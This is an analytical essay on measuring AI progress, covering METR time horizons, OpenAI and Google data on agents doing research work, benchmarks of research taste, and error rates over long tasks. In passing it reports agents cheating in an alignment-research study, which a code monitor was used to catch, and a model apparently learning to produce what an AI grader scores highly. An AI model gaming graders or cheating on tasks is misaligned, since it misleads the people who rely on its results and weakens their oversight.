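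The exponential version leads to strange conclusions if it is taken as a scale of ability. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to the horizon, that single update added more ability than all previous progress in AI combined.

Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may reflect how long people take on harder tasks. The time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a model that improves by equal steps in difficulty would show exponential growth when its progress is measured in human time. An adult who recalls that 7 × 8 is 56 might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that a doctoral student finishes in an afternoon, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics.

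Part of this objection has a good answer. METR measures or estimates human times separately from the models' scores, so the exponential trend is a finding, as Lewis accepts, and not built into the definition. Employers also pay for time, so someone who wants to know how long a job an agent can take over can use the horizon whether or not it is proportional to ability. The objection is strongest against statements such as "AI is now ten times more capable" or "this model was the biggest leap so far".

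Even on METR's own tasks, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

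By METR's estimates, the best models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may have required little improvement. The easy stretch can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 12 hours over the following year, because all of that growth came after it.

### From the curve to a forecast

So far, the long-run trend in METR's time horizons has predicted later measurements quite well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed, but the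 trend was a better guide than Cotra's reaction to one noisy estimate.

Forecasts that extend the line much further depend on assumptions that the data can't settle. An AGI should be able to do tasks of any length, so horizons would have to start growing faster than exponentially before AGI arrives. METR considers this a good argument but notes that there is little evidence about how much faster they would grow. In one forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, changing the single parameter that controls this moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean, because METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people.

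The curve is least informative about bottlenecks. In terms of Amdahl's law, a time horizon helps somewhat in estimating k, the speed-up on well-specified tasks, but not s, the share of the whole job that such tasks make up. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over. An agent may need half as many interventions, but METR expects each remaining failure to be more complicated and to take longer to fix. METR says that converting horizons into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

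Success rates can differ greatly between METR's tasks and a company's own research tasks. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 90% of three-hour tasks like METR's. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded unaided at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

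## How well do AI agents do real research and engineering work?

The 46% figure comes from one of two studies OpenAI did of its own research staff, published on 6 September and 18 November 2026. They are the most detailed public record of what happens when skilled people give AI agents real work. The tasks were whatever the researchers needed done that day, such as finding out why an experiment crashed or writing code to serve a new model.

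### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

Real research and engineering work has no answer key, so OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judges from researchers' sessions with coding agents whether the agent succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and calculated a success rate for each group. The September study left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

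These choices affect what the success rates mean. Nobody timed people on the tasks, so some tasks may be in the wrong time group. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes much of the work whose quality is hard to judge. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so some failures may also count as successes.

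Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate at which OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at and stop delegating other tasks, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

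Agents succeed at many other tasks with some help. In the six months before the September study, the researcher intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs a one-line correction may still save hours, but someone has to notice the mistake.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

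| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

In broader categories, the rates from August to October were 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Part of the difference may be due to task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a serving system. Whatever its cause, the difference matters for bottlenecks because a new model needs training environments and serving code as well as monitoring. Agents that reliably monitor a run don't remove the need for people to build the systems it depends on.

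### What the extra agent time is worth

Researchers use agents far more than these success rates might suggest. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. This rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from over $7,000 in August to $23,000 in October. At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days would come to $600,000, though OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than its list price.

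Agents' working hours grew just as quickly. OpenAI counts eight hours of agent activity as one agent-workday. The average rose from 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in May to 5.7 in October, equivalent to each researcher running about two agents around the clock. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over 10% ran at least 16.

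These all measure input, so an agent that spends six hours on a failed attempt still adds most of an agent-workday. OpenAI therefore also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

The headcount answer gives a rough idea of how much researchers think agents help. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that loses 40% of its people needs agents to multiply the output of the rest by 1.67 to keep total output the same. The multiplier would be lower if the team could choose to lose its least productive members. A gain of two thirds of a researcher's day, spread over 5.7 agent-workdays, is about an eighth of a researcher's day for each agent-workday. This fraction is imprecise because the calculation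 mixes a median opinion with an average of usage, but it shows why agents can work most of the hours without producing most of the output.

In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Such answers show that researchers value agents highly, but they are weaker evidence of how much time agents save, because people can badly misjudge the time saved, as a trial of software developers found.

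### Who supplied the ideas

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people and said that models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the stages after pretraining) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

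This is a small set of recollections, and people may struggle to divide the credit for an idea that emerged in a long exchange. The change between the two models came within about two months, in one area of research. It could be the start of a trend or reflect which projects happened to go into each model.

OpenAI's usage data also suggest that people still choose most of what to work on. For the September study, OpenAI used a scheme from Epoch AI to classify the text its agents produced. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every category between January and August, especially in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. This measure somewhat understates planning, because deciding to drop a project takes far less text than writing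 a program.

Some of the researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this advantage would last.

### Google's figures are similar

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published with the model in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although agents were automating some parts of it.

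A single measure of automation can be misleading. According to iXBT's summary, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but staff delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. People contributed to the other 88%, and a person reviews every change before release. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much time engineers save. An agent could write 90% of a program and an engineer could still spend an afternoon fixing the rest.

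Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test. People remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing problems in training. Google's judgment that research had not sped up overall is based on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, so it is less reliable than the counts of code changes.

Google staff also disagreed about how well Argon's test scores reflected its usefulness. Some found its programming uneven, for example when it built websites and apps, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. Others were confident that Google had caught up with its rivals.

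### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares data from Google and OpenAI with forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimates the real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

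The benchmark side of this comparison is partly a projection, based on a rule of thumb that METR's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest measured value on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for a model from early 2026.

The figure for work is also uncertain. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure up to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools, so the raw figure is lower. Naam says other reasonable adjustments would not change the overall conclusion much.

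Much of the gap may arise because METR relies on newcomers' times, and Naam accepts that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task it lists as three hours might take one of METR's contractors 30. Correcting for a tenfold difference, the top of the range, would shrink the gaps from 41 and 33 times to about 4 and 3.

Vague and impossible requests also shorten an agent's time horizon, especially at high success rates. If one request in ten were impossible as written, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the feasible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If β is 1 in METR's success curve, this would halve the 80% horizon but cut the 50% horizon by only a fifth. If one request in four were impossible, the agent could never reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks. METR removes faulty tasks from its benchmark where it can, but researchers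 at work send agents unscreened requests.

The apparent size of the gap therefore depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two published rates for each month gives a rough estimate of the difference, assuming every task is at the geometric midpoint of its group (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

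The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The October figure matches Naam's partly by coincidence, since Naam's includes an upward adjustment. At 50%, OpenAI's figure is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours, and a tenfold difference between specialists and contractors would explain nearly all of that gap.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is based on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The rough fit also shows little growth at 80% between March and October. At 50%, however, the horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but kept failing at a persistent share of short ones. Some of those failures may come from impossible requests, which better models won't fix.

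Changes in what people delegate could also hide progress. For example, agents might succeed at 60% of routine three-hour tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones, while researchers delegate only the routine ones. If a better model succeeds at 80% and 40%, and researchers then delegate equal numbers of both, the overall success rate stays at 60% even though the agent improved at both kinds of task. OpenAI found researchers delegating longer and more complex tasks during 2026, which gives this explanation some support. The bias OpenAI warned about, in which researchers learn to choose tasks that suit agents, would instead make progress look larger than it is. Nobody has published enough detail to show which effect is larger.

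Naam's comparison gives good reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour benchmark horizon can be left alone for three days' work. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly the gap is growing, because Google has released its task data for only one period, OpenAI changed its method between its two studies, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

### What happened when METR ran a trial

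Company records have no control group to show how long the same work takes without AI. METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to supply one. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

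These developers were close to a worst case for AI, because they already knew the code and worked quickly without help. Even so, they misjudged AI's effect on their own work, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks researchers how much agents help them. OpenAI's staff may be better judges, since they use agents all day and newer models are far more capable, but no published experiment has tested whether they are.

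The slowdown finding is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers a follow-up study published in February and concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially. METR also decided that its method had become unreliable.

One reason was that developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they might have to do them by hand. Suppose a developer has two tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would halve the time for the first and make no difference to the second. With both tasks in the trial, the average saving is 25%. If the developer holds back the first, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data indicated.

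The other reason was that developers had started running several agents at once. If three agents each take three hours on a job the developer could do in two, timing each job separately shows a slowdown. But all three jobs are finished in three hours, instead of the six the developer would have needed.

METR is changing the design of these studies and looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts. Transcript analysis would avoid the problem of developers' reluctance to work without AI, but it would have the same problem as OpenAI's studies, which only estimate how long a person would have taken.

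### Prompting and review as a limit

The time that people spend on delegated work helps to explain why early agents could slow them down. Someone has to write the instructions, check the result and redo the work if the agent has failed. If writing takes w hours, checking takes c, the task would take T by hand and the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is

w + c + (1 − p)T

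Delegating a task saves time only if the agent's success rate, p, is greater than (w + c)/T, where w is the time spent writing the request, c is the time spent checking the result, and T is the time the task takes without an agent. In a hypothetical three-hour task with 15 minutes of writing and 30 minutes of checking, the agent needs a success rate above 25%. At OpenAI's March rate of 23%, delegating takes slightly more time than it saves. At October's 46%, the expected time falls to about 2 hours 22 minutes, a saving of a fifth. This calculation treats failed attempts as worthless, though real ones often leave something useful behind. Still, it shows how a moderate rise in success could turn agents from a nuisance into something researchers use all day.

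By the same formula, an agent that never fails can make this researcher at most four times as fast, because the researcher still spends 45 minutes writing and checking for each task. That limits the researcher to ten such tasks in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents are available or how fast they work.

On Lenny's Podcast in December 2025, Alexander Embiricos, who leads Codex at OpenAI, described people's typing and multitasking speed as an underappreciated limit on progress towards AGI. He argued that people can't make full use of the agents' speed as long as they have to write every prompt and validate the results. He proposed redesigning systems so that agents help without being asked each time and check more of their own work.

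OpenAI's later data suggest that the prompting half of the problem is already easing. Agent time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026, surely without researchers typing eleven times as much. OpenAI's September count of agents running at once includes subagents, which other agents launch, so one instruction from a person can start a lot of work.

Review is harder to hand over to agents. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unsupervised run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up a toolkit for building agents. The toolkit had about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 automated tests. In the morning, human reviewers accepted two of the model's optimisations and rejected four. The accepted changes cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the software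 load 21% faster.

Reviewers kept two of the six proposals, which is a good result for one night. But this depended on engineers who could tell which two to keep. Merging all six would have saved them time but put four unwanted changes into software that other companies use.

Agents can take over more of the checking when a test can answer the question, such as whether a program still runs or has become faster. Self-checking is less useful when an agent has misunderstood what the researcher wanted, because it may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. A second agent might catch the error, or might make the same one if it runs on the same model. Staff at OpenAI still rate themselves above AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, and at picking promising research directions, so people are left mostly with the review that depends on judgment.

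## Does skill on tasks with checkable answers carry over to judgment?

Much recent progress in AI has come from training models on tasks that a computer can score. If that training also improves judgment, agents will take over the reviewing and planning that OpenAI's researchers still do, much as they took over coding. If it doesn't, judgment could remain a bottleneck while scores in coding and mathematics keep rising.

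### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common version, the training program compares the score of each attempt with the average for all the model's attempts at the same task:

A = r − r̄

Here r is the score of one attempt and r̄ is the average. The difference A, called the advantage, determines how much training makes that attempt more or less likely.

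Suppose a model writes eight versions of a program and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, which is 0.75 for the two successes and −0.25 for the six failures. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely, including any poor steps that did no harm. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

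This method needs a large supply of tasks that the model can do some of the time and that can be scored quickly and accurately. Code and mathematics suit it well, because a computer can run a set of tests in seconds. A team choosing a research direction may need a year to find out whether the choice was good, and it can't go back and try others from the same starting point. The result also depends on luck and on how well the team did the work. Research on the dangers of AI sometimes has no result to check, because it often involves forecasting the behaviour of future systems, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE*.

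Even on checkable tasks, a model learns little from each score. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, explains that a model may reason for hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its answer was right. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the average is about 0.01 bits. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every fragment of text. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of reinforcement learning may use computing power only a millionth as efficiently.

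If learning costs that much, companies can't afford to train every skill separately. They need training in one skill to improve others.

### The hope of early 2025

When companies trained models to follow instructions, the models became more helpful with almost everything users asked, including kinds of requests that had not come up in training. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that skill at reasoning would carry over in the same way from mathematics and code to messier work.

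According to Wiblin, skill on tasks with checkable answers mostly didn't carry over to judgment. The new models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but this did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had made them expect AGI later. Transfer from checkable to uncheckable work had been one plausible route to very rapid gains, and the employee now thought it was basically ruled out.

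This is one anonymous person's view, from January 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. But Wiblin had already argued that if agents became good at working independently, it would be because companies had trained them on that kind of work. The employee could be right about transfer and still have lengthened their timeline too much, because companies may have produced some of the same skills by training for them directly.

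Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared current models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Sutskever also suspects that companies choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than at work.

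### A training environment for every skill

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) sees evidence for the same diagnosis in the training environments that AI companies buy. An industry of suppliers builds these environments, each of which lets a model practise a skill such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel argues that if models will soon learn such skills on the job, the environments are pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

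Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that it isn't worth building one training process for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, then another for that laboratory's next small task.

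Some people reply that companies need to train only one skill, AI research, because an automated researcher could then work out how to build a general learner. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that companies also train models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill an AI researcher doesn't need. This last point is weak, because a company that fully expected to automate AI research next year would still want paying customers in the meantime.

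Another reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much most jobs depend on company-specific skills.

Patel's dilemma also leaves out a middle case, in which training on one task helps somewhat with similar tasks. Enough environments might then cover most of the work people do, even if models never learn as efficiently as people. If each environment also taught the model 50 neighbouring tasks, 1,000 environments could cover 50,000 tasks instead of 1,000. The two sides mainly disagree about the size of this spillover, which can't be inferred from the number of environments companies buy.

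### Making judgment easier to score

Companies can also try to train judgment directly by having a second model grade the work against written criteria and using that grade in place of a test's pass or fail. A research proposal, for example, might earn two points for naming a result that would prove the idea wrong and one for a realistic budget.

A model trained against an AI grader may learn to produce what the grader scores highly instead of learning good judgment. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is an impression from early use, and it doesn't establish that training against AI graders caused the problem. AI graders' scores also tend to bunch around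 the average, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. If eight proposals of very different quality all get 6 out of 10, each one's advantage, meaning its score relative to the group average, is zero.

A second approach uses decisions whose results are already known. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a benchmark of 99 problems from published medicinal chemistry research. In most, the model sees what the chemists knew at one point in a project. In one problem, it must predict how three related compounds will behave, and the chemists' later experiments supply the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing compounds and predicting their properties were among the harder parts for GPT-6 Astra.

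OpenAI presents this as a test. Companies could make training tasks the same way, but those tasks would cover only choices that somebody followed up. If the chemists dropped a promising compound without testing it, nobody could tell from the records whether a model was right to prefer it.

### What success in mathematics shows

Mathematics provides the best evidence that training on checkable tasks can produce more than routine skill. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists several results that AI systems had produced by 2026. They include a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down after a finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

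Finding a proof when there is no known method requires some sense of which unfinished approaches are worth pursuing, and reinforcement learning can develop that sense. Over many attempts, promising steps appear more often in successful proofs than in failed ones, so training makes those steps more likely. Checkable tasks can therefore teach judgment about how to reach a goal, but a proof checker doesn't measure whether the theorem was worth proving.

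Tests in other sciences show the same divide. According to iXBT's *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems prepared by physicists, each of which would take a world-class expert almost a day. In several cases the physicists first marked its answer wrong and then found the error in their own solution. But all the problems called for known methods, and iXBT notes that models are still worse at choosing an important problem or recognising when to change direction.

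In November 2026 Anthropic had teams of specialists attempt difficult scientific projects with Claude Mythos 5.2. In its report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic rates the model as highly capable in literature review and computational analysis, but also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

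### Can models recognise good research?

TASTE tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other. For these 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

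The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the best models at general agent tasks. This is evidence against broad transfer, because whatever made those models good at agent tasks did not also lead them to share the experts' preferences.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If all 19 models had been guessing, there would have been a roughly 40% chance that at least one reached 60%. But Fable 5 probably wasn't only lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

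Some of Fable 5's errors came from a specific bias. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A bias like this should be easier to correct than a general lack of judgment.

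The human judgments are also less reliable than the 77% figure suggests. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, and the 77% applies only to pairs chosen for a clear difference. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even when experts agree, they may be wrong about which project would succeed.

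Newer models seem to do worse. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (November 2026) that once a shortcut is removed from the test, scores decline over time, especially among OpenAI's models, and eventually fall below chance. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a model that reliably scores lower tends to prefer what the experts reject. Mowshowitz suggests that models and experts may simply have different philosophies of research. Either way, several months of rapid progress on checkable work had not brought models closer to the experts' choices.

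*IdeaTaste* (2026) depends less on opinion because it compares models' proposals with what researchers in four research areas published in 2026. Six models received the literature of those areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the specific approaches the researchers used.

A benchmark like this penalises good ideas that nobody else had. To allow for that, experts also rated proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. They rated the AI proposals closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models had probably not found opportunities that people had missed. This fits METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful.

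### When trying many ideas can replace judgment

Models look much stronger when they can test their ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, saw the model's scores on several benchmarks and tried again. Because agents sometimes cheat, a monitor read their code and the final test included a benchmark they had never seen.

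For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Human direction did not help the agents either, as 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose where to start.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best score also makes that result look somewhat better than it is. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the model's behaviour without damaging its general abilities. The researchers might have found and fixed such faults after one trial run.

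The agents still have a real advantage, because they could try 150 ideas cheaply. At about $4 an hour each in model fees, five agents cost $960 for the full 48 hours, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. But people chose which behaviours to reduce and which benchmarks defined success, so the agents didn't have to decide what was worth working on.

Better judgment is most valuable when experiments are expensive. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work and 20% of a researcher's do. If the agent can try 150 ideas and the researcher only one, the agent has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, while the researcher has a 20% chance. If experiments are so expensive that each can run only three, the agent's chance falls to 6% and the researcher's rises to 49%.

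Testing a new pretraining method is much closer to the case of three experiments than to that of 150. Researchers can try the method on small models first, but it may work there and still fail in a large one, and no company can repeat a full-size training run 150 times. Pretraining is also the area where OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra.

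## Why is reliability over long tasks hard to reach?

Research requires carrying out a project as well as choosing it, and a long job gives an agent many chances to spoil the result. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the job. The chance of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. To finish the job 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, making a hundredth as many errors.

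An agent that can fix its own mistakes is much more likely to finish a long task correctly. If it gets one step in 100 wrong and fixes none of its errors, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, and the chance rises to about 90%.

### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's time horizons. Ord assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. A two-hour task is then like two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has to succeed at both, so doubling the length squares the success rate. If T is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds at half of tasks of length T, a quarter of tasks of length 2T and an eighth of tasks of length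 3T. For a task of any length t,

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent's chance of finishing a task halves with each additional length T, just as the number of radioactive atoms halves with each half-life. This is why an agent that can do a day's work can't be counted on to do two days' work. If it has an even chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a one in four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

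Turning the formula round gives the longest task an agent can do at a chosen success rate p:

t = T × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon is about 8.7 hours and the 99% horizon is about 23 minutes.

Measured horizons shrink faster than Ord's formula predicts as the required success rate rises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR measured 15. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula gives a ratio of about three.

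Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which added a second number, k, to the formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. The table shows the resulting success rates for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

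| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than the constant rate implies, and worse at short ones. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 4 hours and a 99% horizon of less than a minute and a half. The 99% figure is little more than a guess, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and Ord concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain".

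### Do agents recover from their mistakes?

One explanation for the falling risk is that agents correct some of their errors. METR staff reviewed about 60 failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that failed. People may be even better at recovering from mistakes, which would explain their lower k.

But the pattern could also appear if agents never repaired anything. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. The overall success rate is then 75% on one-hour tasks, 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on twenty-hour tasks. The rate drops steeply and then levels off because, by ten hours, nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. This makes the agent seem less likely to fail the further it gets, even though the risk is constant within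 every task.

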